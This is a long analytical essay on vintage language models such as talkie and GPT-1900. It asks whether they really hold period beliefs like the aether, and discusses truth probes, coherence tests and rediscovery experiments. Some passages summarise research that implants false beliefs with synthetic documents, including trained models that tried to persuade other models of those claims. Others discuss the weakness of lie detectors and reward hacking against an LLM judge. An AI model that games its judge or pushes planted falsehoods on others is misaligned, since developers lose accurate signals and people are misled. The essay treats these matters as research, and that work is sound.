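Both versions of talkie sounded too modern on the Chronologic benchmark, meaning later than the date in the question, which may be 1840. This result may therefore not contradict Breen's. About a third of the questions concern the years 1831 to 1880 and the rest 1881 to 1930. If they are spread evenly within each period, the average requested date is 1889. The base version would then sound on average like a text from about 1919, and the chat version like one from about 1901.

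So a model can write like a text from 1901 and still give 1860 as the year. The two tests measure different things, and only Chronologic names a date. Underwood and colleagues suggest that talkie sounds late because its corpus probably contains more text from the end of the period than the beginning. The prompts may add to this, since present-day scholars wrote the descriptions and many of the questions. Breen's poems suggest that modern wording makes talkie write more like the most recent text in its corpus.

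The gap of about 18 years between the two versions fits Breen's suggestion that chat training made talkie more old-fashioned. But the chat version has also learned to follow instructions, so it may be making better use of the date in the prompt. Its fidelity score of 87.7 can't show which explanation is right. A model that always wrote in the same voice from the middle of the period would still score about 50, even if half of its answers ranked later than every genuine passage and the other half earlier. The dating program's errors would blur the ranks and raise the score further.

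A better test would leave the date out. Someone could have the base version complete a sentence such as "The year is" a hundred times, as van Adrichem and colleagues did with modern base models, and compare the results with Breen's. Breen reports no such count for the base version.

Chat training probably made talkie answer from an earlier period by default, given the effect of Natural Questions on Llama 2, but it may not have changed the aether answer much. In the invented mixture of periods that gave the aether 81% for a plain question, raising the weight of pre-1905 text from 58% to 80% and cutting post-1919 text from 21% to 8% raises that figure only to 89%. The base model would already have most of the preference for the aether. Chat training may have done more to make the answer sound settled, since etiquette manuals and encyclopedias present claims as fact and rarely weigh one view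 against another.

### Whose voice it is

Breen also asked 70 copies of talkie for their profession, age and place of residence. Nearly all the answers described men, and surprisingly many placed them in London. Their professions included physician, journalist, compositor and "gentleman", roughly the people who wrote and printed English books in the nineteenth century. A theoretical physicist of 1930 would be rare among them, and talkie answers questions about light more like an educated general reader. Its manners come partly from conduct books and partly from what Claude preferred.

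This matters to anyone using such a model as evidence about the past. *Time Machine Experiments* sets out four conditions that a study with a vintage model should meet. The table applies them to the exchange reported on Bluesky.

| Condition | What researchers should establish | The aether exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Historical grounding | Which texts the model learned from, and whose views they represent | The talkie team has not published a breakdown by date or subject |
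| Temporal integrity | That later information is absent from the whole system, including chat training and prompts | Some later text leaked in, and two Claude models helped with the chat training |
| Interaction specification | What the user asked, how often, and how the answers were chosen | One user's selection, with no count of attempts |
| Comparative attribution | What else differs between the vintage model and the one it is compared with | No comparison |

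Even a study that met all four would not show what people in 1930 believed. *Time Machine Experiments* says so, and describes a vintage model as an extension of what people wrote and libraries preserved. Its own experiment studied present-day people, and those who talked with talkie came away with a lower opinion of the moral values of a century ago.

A model's "opinion" depends heavily on how researchers obtain it. In preparing their test, the researchers had talkie complete sentences with a moral verdict and a reason. The prompt "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" produced answers about childbirth until they added the word "deliberately". When they joined the reason to the verdict with "because", the model repeated the verdict as its own reason, so they used "The reason is that" instead, which fixed the problem. Across 25 samples of each sentence, the reasons almost never recurred, and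 on euthanasia and the physical punishment of children even the verdicts conflicted.

They also compared talkie's usual verdicts with the earliest opinion polls they could find on eight of the topics, and the two agreed on five. This is weak support, since coin flips would match at least five of eight about 36% of the time. The polls were also late, since Gallup's questions began in 1935 and some used here date from the 1960s. The abortion poll was about a specific case, while talkie's sentence was general.

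There is no poll of physicists' views on the aether. Historians have to work out what physicists thought in 1930 from their publications, teaching and letters, and talkie's training data did not include letters that had not been printed by then.

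## Whether the model believes what it says

Talkie can write sentences about the aether that Oliver Lodge might have written, but its other answers may not fit the rest of his physics. A user who has seen it defend the aether can predict its answers about moving clocks or the experiment of 1887 only if its answers about light follow from one picture of the world.

### What would count as a belief

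An experimenter can find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely by offering her a dollar if the claim she picks is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this doesn't work with a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can read and change any number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, and they propose four requirements for calling such a state belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

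| Requirement | What it demands | An example with the aether |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about settled matters that the model should know | It marks "Paris is in France" as true before anyone relies on it for questions about light |
| Coherence | Rewordings get the same verdict, and a claim and its denial get opposite ones | "Light needs a medium" and "Light can't cross a truly empty space" go together |
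| Uniformity | The same state works for every subject | A state found with sentences about cities also works for optics |
| Use | The model relies on the state when it produces text | Changing the state changes the model's answers about radio |

The accuracy requirement may not rule out belief in the aether. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking only that beliefs be reasonable given the training text. They decided against this for ordinary models because it is hard to say which falsehoods a reader of most of the web ought to believe, and because true beliefs better explain why a model performs well. But they allow that a standard of reasonableness may suit models trained on specially chosen text, such as talkie. They also cite the philosopher David Lewis, who held that we should ascribe to a person even the errors we would have made with his evidence and training. By that standard, talkie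 could believe that "light travels in an aether that nobody can detect", even though physicists have discarded the idea.

A person can believe in the aether and still be coherent, as Lorentz was, so the way to test talkie is to check its answers against each other rather than against relativity.

### The case for role play

Some researchers doubt that a language model contains anything that could hold beliefs. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds describe a conversational model as an improviser that plays characters. The text so far suggests what sort of person is speaking, and the model continues as such a person would. They write that there is no "true authentic voice" underneath and that it is "role-play all the way down". Their argument is mainly about base models, which have had no post-training, with a prompt that sets up a dialogue.

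They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model doesn't have to settle on one at the start, because each answer only has to fit the earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Talkie's answers about the date seem to vary in the same way. When Breen asked who was president, one run gave Herbert Hoover and another gave James Buchanan.

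Shanahan and colleagues also consider a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which names France, the 2018 winners, as world champions. They describe the model as playing a knowledgeable person "from the standpoint of 2018", whereas a person who gave the same answer would be making an honest mistake. On the same account, talkie defends the aether because it is playing an educated person of about 1880.

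This view explains why a period frame can change the physics in an answer as well as the style. It also helps distinguish a model's confidence in a claim from how often the model asserts it. A physicist who thought the aether 70% likely to exist would tell you, every time you asked, that it probably does. A model that flatly asserts the aether's existence in seven conversations out of ten and denies it in the other three is behaving like ten people who disagree, rather than one physicist with 70% confidence.

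Sceptics sometimes go further and argue that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system reaches it. Natural selection favoured leaving descendants, and people still came to track the truth about many things. An internal record of which statements are true might likewise help a model predict text. Even a model that only plays parts could use such a record, because an actor playing a liar or an expert has to know which statements are true. Experiments are needed to find out whether talkie keeps one.

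### How a truth probe works

The standard tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read something out of a model's internal activity. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, gave labelled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Each of its 32 layers turns every token into a list of 4,096 numbers. They recorded the list at the final full stop, where the model has been able to combine information from the whole sentence. If h is that list and μ is the average list over all the training statements, the probe computes

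p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)).

Here w is a list of 4,096 weights, the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and σ again maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts w until true statements score high and false ones low. Researchers call w a truth direction because it picks out one direction in the space of all such lists.

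Success with more sentences about cities proves little, so researchers then test the probe on other kinds of statements. They usually report the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a result near 0 means the probe separates the two groups but scores the false statements higher.

Early probes did badly on such tests. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy on data that contained no negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Newer work by Poulis and colleagues found this failure in layers 4 to 10. There, a probe trained on plain statements about cities classified almost all new plain statements correctly but got almost all negated ones wrong, labelling "The city of Paris is not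 in Australia" as false. A probe that registered only whether "Paris" and "Australia" belong together would make this mistake. Probes trained the same way on the middle and later layers handled both kinds of sentence.

The same weakness could easily produce a false result about the aether. An early-layer probe might score "Light waves travel through the aether" as true only because those words appeared together in thousands of books. It would then also score "Light waves do not travel through the aether" as true.

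The choice of statements and prompts also affects what a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for arithmetic and counting worked only in later layers, and that telling the model to judge correctness changed the direction the probes found. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) adds preliminary evidence that only capable models have a consistent truth direction. Talkie has less knowledge than its web-trained twin, so a probe might fail because talkie has no such direction for any topic, including light.

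### "True" or "commonly asserted"

Training a truth probe requires statements that nobody disputes, and on those statements many other properties coincide with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein list being easy to verify online, being believed by most Westerners and being accepted by the scientific community, among others. A probe that has learned one of these properties instead of truth will pass every test made of settled facts. It will fail only on statements where that property and truth differ, such as the false claim that light waves need a medium, which the scientific community accepted in 1890.

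*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) also gives a reason to expect this kind of mix-up inside the model. It suggests that a model might learn to separate true from false because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that can tell which kind of text it is reading will predict the rest better. A toy model with a single layer memorised individual facts within a few steps and only much later learned to separate true from false. The paper's experiments with pretrained language models fitted the same pattern.

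With talkie's corpus, this mechanism would probably group the aether with true claims, because Victorian optics textbooks discuss it alongside correct statements. It should group phlogiston, the substance eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies gave off, with false claims, because by 1930 books had been describing it as a mistake for more than a century.

But a relativity textbook of the 1920s is also full of correct statements, so "Light needs a medium" and "Light needs no medium" might both score as true in talkie. A high score for the first statement would be evidence of a belief in the aether only if the second scored low.

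### Beliefs that researchers put in

Researchers have learned most about depth of belief by deliberately giving models false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues tried to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The claims ranged from invented news to "gravity follows an inverse cube law" (the true law is an inverse square). They tried writing a persuasive system prompt and editing the model's parameters directly, which worked poorly. They also trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true and mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

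They measured how deeply the model had absorbed a claim by checking whether it used the claim in loosely related tasks, whether it held on to the claim under pressure, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for known truths. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that had deeply absorbed this should write the higher temperature into the software for a smart oven, and should estimate a larger maintenance budget for a bakery because hotter ovens wear out sooner.

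On tasks like these, the prompted models did about as well as the ones trained on documents, but they did much worse under pressure. When Slocum and colleagues told a model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, the prompted models often dropped the claim, while the trained ones mostly kept it. The trained models also kept the claim through four rounds of argument with another model, and often tried to persuade the other model to accept it. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. In one transcript, a model noted that 350°F was common advice and still settled on 450°F.

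Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the exception. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when the model had to find the error in a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false.

The probe results were harder to interpret. An ordinary truth probe classified most implanted claims as true, including those that came only from a prompt. Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, using a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true claims added. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. They warn that such a difference need not mean the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because the stricter probe was partly detecting how normal or hypothetical a statement seemed.

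For a modern model, the aether would be like the inverse cube law, a claim at odds with the physics in the rest of its training text. But the aether fits most of what talkie's corpus contains about light, so talkie's belief in it should be fairly stable. If talkie says that moving clocks run slow, that may be the claim it abandons under questioning. The comparison isn't exact, because Llama was trained on the false claims only after it had learned the true ones.

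Training can also make a model treat a claim in its prompt more like a belief. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the researchers trained a model on documents about thousands of false claims, with a marked field before each document stating its claim. They then put new claims in that field. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's answers counted as belief, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. When challenged, the trained model gave up its claims more readily than models trained on documents about a single claim.

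They also translated the activity in the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". In the original model, these terms appeared far more often when the prompt contained a false claim. In the trained model, a false claim produced no more of them than a true one. An ordinary model can therefore answer as if a false claim in its prompt were true while its internal activity still represents the claim as wrong, and enough training can remove that internal sign.

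### A modern Victorian and a vintage one

A modern chat model playing a physicist of 1885 is in much the same position as the original model in that experiment. It can defend the aether at length while probably still representing it internally as a discarded idea.

A long role-play can hide whether a model believes what it says, though. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a factuality probe for Gemma 3, a Google model, and made sure it still worked when the model was told to give opposite answers. They then replayed a conversation in which a model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By the end, the probe's readings for questions about chakras had reversed, so that false answers scored as factual, while its readings for general science had hardly changed.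 Gemma's accuracy also fell from 78% to 0% on chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun had very little effect. Lampinen and colleagues think this suggests that the model adopts a role while its knowledge stays the same. The effect was strongest in the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, and almost absent in the one with 4 billion.

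Having a modern model play a Victorian physicist for an hour of conversation might reverse its reading on the aether, while asking it for an obviously fictional Victorian letter might not. Either way, the next conversation starts from the modern view, because the model's parameters have not changed.

If talkie stops playing a Victorian when a user starts a new conversation, it may have no settled view of the aether to return to, and may just start playing another writer from its corpus. Talkie has probably learned the relativity answer as well, since models trained on conflicting accounts can keep both, but that doesn't mean it has learned that one replaced the other. Modern text often describes the aether as something physicists used to believe in. Talkie's corpus has some passages like this, from writers like Jeans, but it also has Lodge insisting that the aether exists, and a great many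 older books in which the question never comes up.

A model that defends the aether may or may not believe what it says. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that a model trained to call the sky green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might have learned a reflex with no belief behind it. The paper tested four lie detectors and concluded that none can yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

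Nobody seems to have published a probe of a vintage model. It would not be hard, since anyone can download the three models listed on talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page. A researcher could train probes at every layer of talkie and the twin on facts that were the same in 1930 and today, including negated sentences. The usual lists of cities would need pruning, because "Lahore is in Pakistan" meant nothing in 1930. Before being tried on the aether, the probes should pass a test on other subjects and classify phlogiston as false. If they then scored the aether as true in talkie and false in the twin, the difference would most likely come from the training text. If they scored it as true in both, they would probably be reacting to words that often appear together.

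### Where "ether" sits among other words

Historians who work with language models have found a related problem in how models represent single words. A model turns a word or a text into a list of numbers, and researchers measure the similarity of two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists.

In *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, Koschnick (2026) used such lists to trace how ideas passed between science and technology in about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Koschnick avoided a model trained on modern text for two reasons. Some words have changed their meaning. For example, "fire engine" could once mean a steam engine. A modern model would also place "phlogiston" and "ether" far from other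 scientific terms, although writers of the time treated them as good science.

Koschnick doesn't report measuring the distances for those two words, so the evidence that period text helps is more general. Koschnick scored each patent by how much more it resembled later patents than earlier ones, and compared the scores with how often the patents were later cited. For 1720 to 1800, scores from the period model predicted citations best, but for the first half of the nineteenth century standard models did slightly better. The period model isn't strictly a vintage one, because its original training text runs to 1950, although about 70% of it is from before 1800.

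Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, have the same worry about much more recent science. They argue that later text can mask or distort connections between ideas that mattered only for a while. They trained a separate model for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2025. The lists from different years can't be compared directly, because each model also splits text into tokens differently.

One therefore couldn't measure the distance between talkie's "ether" and the twin's, but one could check within each model whether the word is closer to "electricity" and "gravitation" or to "phlogiston" and "astrology". The test would have to use the word in sentences about light, because "ether" is also an anaesthetic and, in the twin's text, a cryptocurrency.

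Such a result would be better evidence of how people used the word than of what the model takes to be true. Jeans's chapter against the aether links the word with respectable physics, just as one by Lodge in its favour does.

### A coherence test for talkie

Asking talkie questions takes less work than using probes, and it directly tests whether talkie's answers fit together. The next table gives the answers that follow from three coherent positions. Its older aether theory is the simple version, in which the aether is at rest and moving bodies don't shrink. Light travels at about 186,000 miles per second, and the questions use miles because talkie's sources mostly did.

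| Question | Older aether theory | Lorentz's completed theory | Special relativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can light cross a space that contains nothing whatever? | No | No | Yes |
| Does light need a medium to travel through? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two ships pass each other in empty space at a steady speed. Is there a true answer as to which is moving? | Yes | Yes, but nobody can find it out | No |
| Can an instrument in a closed room show how fast the Earth moves through space? | Yes | No | No |
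| Does a rod become shorter when it moves very fast? | No | Yes | Yes, for someone it passes |
| You stand still while a lamp rushes towards you at 1,000 miles per second. How fast do you find its light travelling? | 186,000 | 186,000 | 186,000 |
| The lamp stands still while you rush towards it at 1,000 miles per second. How fast do you find its light travelling? | 187,000 | 186,000 | 186,000 |

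The test measures whether the answers stay in the same column, and no column counts as the right one. The first two questions are opposite forms of the same question, so a model that tends to answer "yes" to everything will contradict itself. An answer of 187,000 to the question about the moving lamp fits none of the three positions, and would suggest that talkie had added the two numbers in the question or was treating light as particles thrown from the lamp. The questions avoid the word "aether" because it might prompt talkie to answer in an older voice.

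A few easy questions should go alongside these. Talkie should be able to say that a bell in a vacuum makes no sound, and that 186,000 plus 1,000 is 187,000. If it gets those wrong, its answers about light can't show whether it believes in the aether.

A tester should ask the chat model each question about fifty times, in a new conversation each time, and then ask all seven together, in random order, in another fifty conversations. The base models of talkie and the twin could complete the same questions rewritten as unfinished sentences.

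Both arrangements are needed because talkie's input includes its earlier answers in the same conversation, so it may just stay in character. Suppose that, when the questions are asked in separate conversations, talkie gives an aether answer to the first 80% of the time and to the one about the ships 70% of the time. If the two answers were independent, they would agree in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of conversations that included both questions. Agreement in 90% of them would show that talkie keeps to a position once it has started answering. If that position still changed from one conversation to the next, Shanahan and colleagues' account would fit well, because each conversation would have its own character. If talkie gave answers from the same column in nearly every conversation, and under several wordings, it would be natural to call that a belief.

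If a probe passed its own tests, a researcher could then use it to check the requirement of use. The researcher would shift talkie's internal activity along the probe's truth direction while talkie processed a sentence about the aether, and see whether its later answers about wireless changed too.

Talkie will probably answer fairly consistently that light needs a medium, because the books it was trained on repeat this so often. Its answers about the rod and the lamps will probably be much less consistent, because there it would have to work out the implications.

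## Whether experimental evidence in a prompt changes the answer

A user who gets an aether answer from talkie could tell it the result of the 1887 experiment and ask again. A modern model wouldn't need to work out what the result means, because it was trained on many accounts of how physicists eventually interpreted it. A vintage model with an early enough cutoff has only the evidence and the old theories, so its reply is a better sign of how it uses evidence.

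### The test that Hassabis proposed

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this idea at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Willison notes that the talkie team lists the same question among its research aims.

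The choice of 1911 makes the test a little easier than it sounds, at least for a model that has learned German. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. A model trained only on English books would have seen much less of this work.

In a variant with a cutoff of 1901, the model has to arrive at special relativity, so the test bears directly on the aether. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, argues that no current model could pass it. It argues that a model might notice the conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's equations but would look for a repair within the old physics, because its standards of what is reasonable come from old text. The essay offers no experiment. Lorentz, who knew the evidence better than almost anyone, did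 what the essay predicts a model would do and repaired the aether theory.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, makes a more careful argument about general relativity by distinguishing three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction extracts a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation for an observation. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too little data for induction and couldn't have deduced his axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. On this account, Einstein must have reached them by abduction, which Zahavy thinks language models are "structurally incapable" of. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) explains that Zahavy traces Einstein's leap to imagining the bodily experience of an observer in a falling elevator. The same paper opens with Max Planck, who in 1900 faced a failure that classical physics couldn't explain away. So the historical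 cases differ in how strongly the evidence required a new theory.

One historical case is not enough to support the conclusion "structurally incapable". In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make discoveries like Einstein's, reports that the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress, although the system combined ideas already in the literature. A proof settles whether such a result is right, but a new postulate about light can't be proved, and physicists took years to decide that Einstein's was worth adopting.

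### GPT-1900 and its physics problems

Nobody seems to have run the test exactly as Hassabis described it. The closest attempt is Michael Hla's GPT-1900, part of his Machina Mirabilis project. The model has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text, nominally all from before 1900. Hla then trained it further on about 2,600 physics texts and on example conversations. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the model card for the version he built his physics models on, he used 32,489 of these conversations, with strong opinions and political positions filtered out.

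The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely. A modern model judged them. Hla used a method called REINFORCE, in which each answer changes the parameters in proportion to

(r − b) × ∇ log p(answer | prompt).

Here r is the judge's score, b is a typical score for comparison, and the last term is the direction of change that makes the answer more probable. Suppose the model answers that light comes in packets one time in a hundred, and the judge gives that answer 1 and all the others 0. If b is the average score, 0.01, the rare answer gets a push of 0.99, and each of the others gets a push of 0.01 in the opposite direction. After many rounds, the rare answer becomes common. The model must sometimes produce that answer without help, but it doesn't need a good reason for doing so.

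The problems included the puzzles about light and motion that led to relativity. An aether physicist had a reply to each of them.

| Problem in the prompt | What an aether physicist could reply | Einstein's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson and Morley find no shift in the fringes | Moving bodies contract, or the Earth drags the aether along | Light has the same speed for all observers in steady motion |
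| Someone keeps pace with a beam of light | She sees a wave standing still, and Maxwell's equations hold only for someone at rest in the aether | Nobody can keep pace with light |
| Lightning strikes both ends of a moving train | The strikes have one true order, and the passenger must allow for her own motion | Observers in relative motion disagree about which events happen at the same time |
| Light crosses an elevator that is speeding up | The beam only seems to curve, because the floor is rising | Gravity must bend light too, because the passenger can't tell gravity from acceleration |

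Suppose the train is 300 metres long and moves at 30 metres per second, and the two strikes happen at the same moment for someone on the embankment. A passenger in the middle meets the light from the front about 10⁻¹³ seconds before the light from the rear. Both theories predict this gap. In the aether theory, it arises because she is moving towards the front flash and away from the rear one. Einstein postulates that both flashes approach her at the same speed. Since they cover equal distances on the train, the front strike must have happened first for her. The example alone gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

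Hla's model failed on most of the problems. It could produce plausible physical language, but it tended to imitate what old books say about the phenomena without connecting them to each other. It favoured classical concepts, and training on additional physics texts appeared to strengthen that tendency. This is expected from next-word training, since those texts consistently described light as a wave in a medium. Training a model on more physics therefore doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the next theory.

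In the elevator problem, GPT-1900 explained the bending of light by gravity pulling on light's medium, as a Victorian might well have done. But the beam also appears to curve in an elevator that is speeding up far from any planet, where there is no gravity. If gravity bent light by pulling on a medium, the two curves would have unrelated causes and match only by coincidence. Einstein's point was that the match is not a coincidence. The effect is also too small for any measurement to have led the model to his answer. Light crosses a three-metre elevator in a hundred-millionth of a second. In that time, a floor accelerating at the rate of a falling stone on Earth rises by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton.

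This answer also bears on Zahavy's argument. The prompt described the scene that Einstein had to imagine, and the model still used the aether in its answer, so picturing the elevator can't be the only hard part. However, GPT-1900 is a very weak model by current standards. It did no better than guessing on the harder school science questions in Luo and colleagues' comparison, so its failure is poor evidence about what a large model would do.

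### Hla's doubts

The most impressive success was on the photoelectric effect, where one of GPT-1900's answers described light as breaking up into a great many separate pulses. This is close to Einstein's idea of light packets. Hla wondered whether the better answers were more than repetition. A plausible source for this one is the Cambridge physicist George Stokes, who in 1897 explained the newly discovered X-rays as a rapid succession of independent pulses in the aether. The model may have reused this description of X-rays to answer a question about light, in which case its apparent discovery came from aether physics.

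Hla's other worry was reward hacking, which happens when a model learns to get high scores from the judge without doing what its developer wanted. A judge trained on quantum theory will probably give a high score to any answer that mentions separate portions of energy. The model can then learn to mention them whenever a prompt describes an odd result with light. As in talkie's chat training, the judge can also pass on a little modern physics, even if the books are carefully filtered.

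The prompts also give the model part of the answer. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the card for one of the reinforcement-learning models, describes the task as reasoning through why nineteenth-century physics "fails to explain the observations". A prompt built around such a contradiction reveals that the model's physics is wrong, so the model only has to explain how. Lorentz would not have agreed that his physics failed to explain the 1887 result. The selection of observations also helps the model, since a physicist in 1900 had hundreds of unexplained results and no list of the ones that would matter.

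The scores also need caution. Hla saved the v6 model at training step 385, where its score on the physics test peaked at 0.58, and later versions did better. Picking the best of many checkpoints by their scores on the same test tends to overstate how good a model is, because the peak is partly luck.

Leakage is a more serious problem here than for talkie's aether answers, because a leaked paragraph can easily cause a false rediscovery. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the card for a stricter variant, notes that the standard GPT-1900 base model was trained on some text from after 1900. Hla's reasoning models were trained on physics texts from as late as 1905.

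Robin Sloan, a novelist, tested talkie on a smaller discovery. In the late 1930s, Claude Shannon showed in his master's thesis that electric circuits can carry out George Boole's logic, an idea on which computers depend. In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, Sloan (2026) asked talkie whether there might be any correspondence between electric circuits and Boole's logic. The question nearly gave the answer away, but talkie replied that logic does not admit of "any illustrations drawn from electricity". Sloan doesn't consider it a fair test, because nobody has trained talkie to reason at length, but thinks connections like Shannon's are a more realistic target for language models than general relativity.

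### How much a null result proves

Evidence changes the odds between two theories only if they disagree about how likely it was. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a theory T after a result E:

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / Σ P(E | T′) × P(T′),

where the sum runs over all the theories under consideration. The next table applies it to the 1887 experiment, with invented starting probabilities for someone who knows all three theories but leans towards the aether.

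| Theory | Before the result | Chance of finding no shift | After the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aether at rest, moving bodies keep their length | 70% | 1% | 2% |
| Aether at rest, moving bodies contract | 20% | 100% | 65% |
| Special relativity | 10% | 100% | 33% |

This person has responded correctly to the evidence. She has almost given up her favourite theory, and she now considers relativity more than three times as probable as before. But if asked whether there is an aether, she will still say that there probably is. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* notes that many physicists took much the same position after 1887.

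No further experiment of this kind would move her from the second row to the third, since Lorentz's completed theory and Einstein's make the same predictions. A judgment about which theory was more plausible to begin with could move her. If she thought the contraction contrived and gave it a starting probability of only 5%, relativity would come out ahead on the same evidence. Einstein made this sort of judgment when he objected to a state of rest that nobody could detect. A language model's starting probabilities come largely from its training corpus, where the aether appears far more often than objections to undetectable rest.

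A tester who tells talkie about the null result shouldn't count every reply that keeps the aether as a failure. A more useful test would be to ask talkie what a better version of the experiment would find. If it still predicts a shift of 0.4 of a fringe, its answer doesn't account for the evidence. If it predicts no shift and gives the contraction as the reason, its answer accounts for the evidence as well as Lorentz's did. A judge that only checks for agreement with Einstein would give both replies the same mark.

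### A model that had read only geocentric astronomy

An older scientific change allows a cleaner experiment because the rejected theory is easier to recognise in a model's answers. In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) tested whether models trained only on astronomy from before Copernicus would ever describe the Earth as moving.

De Bernardis first trained a model with 110 million parameters on 2,851 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, after removing passages on modern astronomy. De Bernardis then trained a copy of this model on works such as Ptolemy's *Almagest* and Aristotle's *On the Heavens*, with references to a moving Earth removed. Many prompts described an observation and left the model to explain it. For instance, Mars sometimes seems to reverse direction across the sky. Ptolemy explained this with a small circle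 carried round on a larger one, and Copernicus explained it with the Earth overtaking Mars. Both explanations fit the observation, much as Lorentz's and Einstein's theories both fit the 1887 Michelson-Morley result.

Each model wrote 1,680 continuations, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small modern model, sorted them.

| Share of continuations | Before the old astronomy | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the Earth moving | 8.3% | 5.7% |
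| Clearly assert that it moves | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Clearly geocentric | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Astronomical, but with no stable position | 41.0% | 54.8% |
| Contain a hedging phrase such as "it would seem" | 11.6% | 20.2% |

The astronomy books made the model vaguer but no more geocentric, whereas GPT-1900 seemed to become more classical with extra texts. The model occasionally described a moving Earth, but it had not rediscovered the idea. About 94% of the continuations were only partly coherent, and one that had the Earth turning on its axis soon became nonsense. Keyword filters may also have missed some indirect references to modern astronomy. De Bernardis thinks the model may have been too small to sustain an explanation over several sentences.

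De Bernardis then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model with about 7 billion parameters, on the same astronomy. The model had already learned that the Earth goes round the Sun, so the experiment tested what the old books would change. The judge labelled each of 560 answers per model for its position and for whether it used premodern explanations, such as celestial spheres and epicycles.

| Model | Geocentric | Heliocentric | Premodern terms | Geocentric, among premodern answers | Heliocentric, among premodern answers |
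|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 8.2% | 21.4% | 30.9% or 35.2% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| After 500 steps | 14.6% | 5.0% | 64.5% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| After 1,000 steps | 15.9% | 2.7% | 65.4% | 23.5% | 2.2% |

(De Bernardis gives two figures for the original model's share of premodern answers.)

The shares of geocentric answers and of answers in premodern terms both roughly doubled. At every stage, just under a quarter of the answers in premodern terms were geocentric. A stricter set of labels gave higher shares but the same pattern. De Bernardis concludes that the old books mainly made Qwen more likely to explain things as a medieval astronomer would, and that this led to the rise in geocentric answers. Qwen could already do this before any fine-tuning, when 13% of its answers to the astronomy prompts were geocentric, compared with 5% for direct questions and none for general prompts.

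The last column fits this account less well. Among premodern answers, the heliocentric share fell from 12.7% to 2.2%, mostly because more answers had no clear position. If it had stayed at 12.7%, the overall heliocentric share would have fallen to about 10% instead of 2.7%. So the fine-tuning changed Qwen's conclusions as well as its style, though mostly by making it stop mentioning that the Earth moves.

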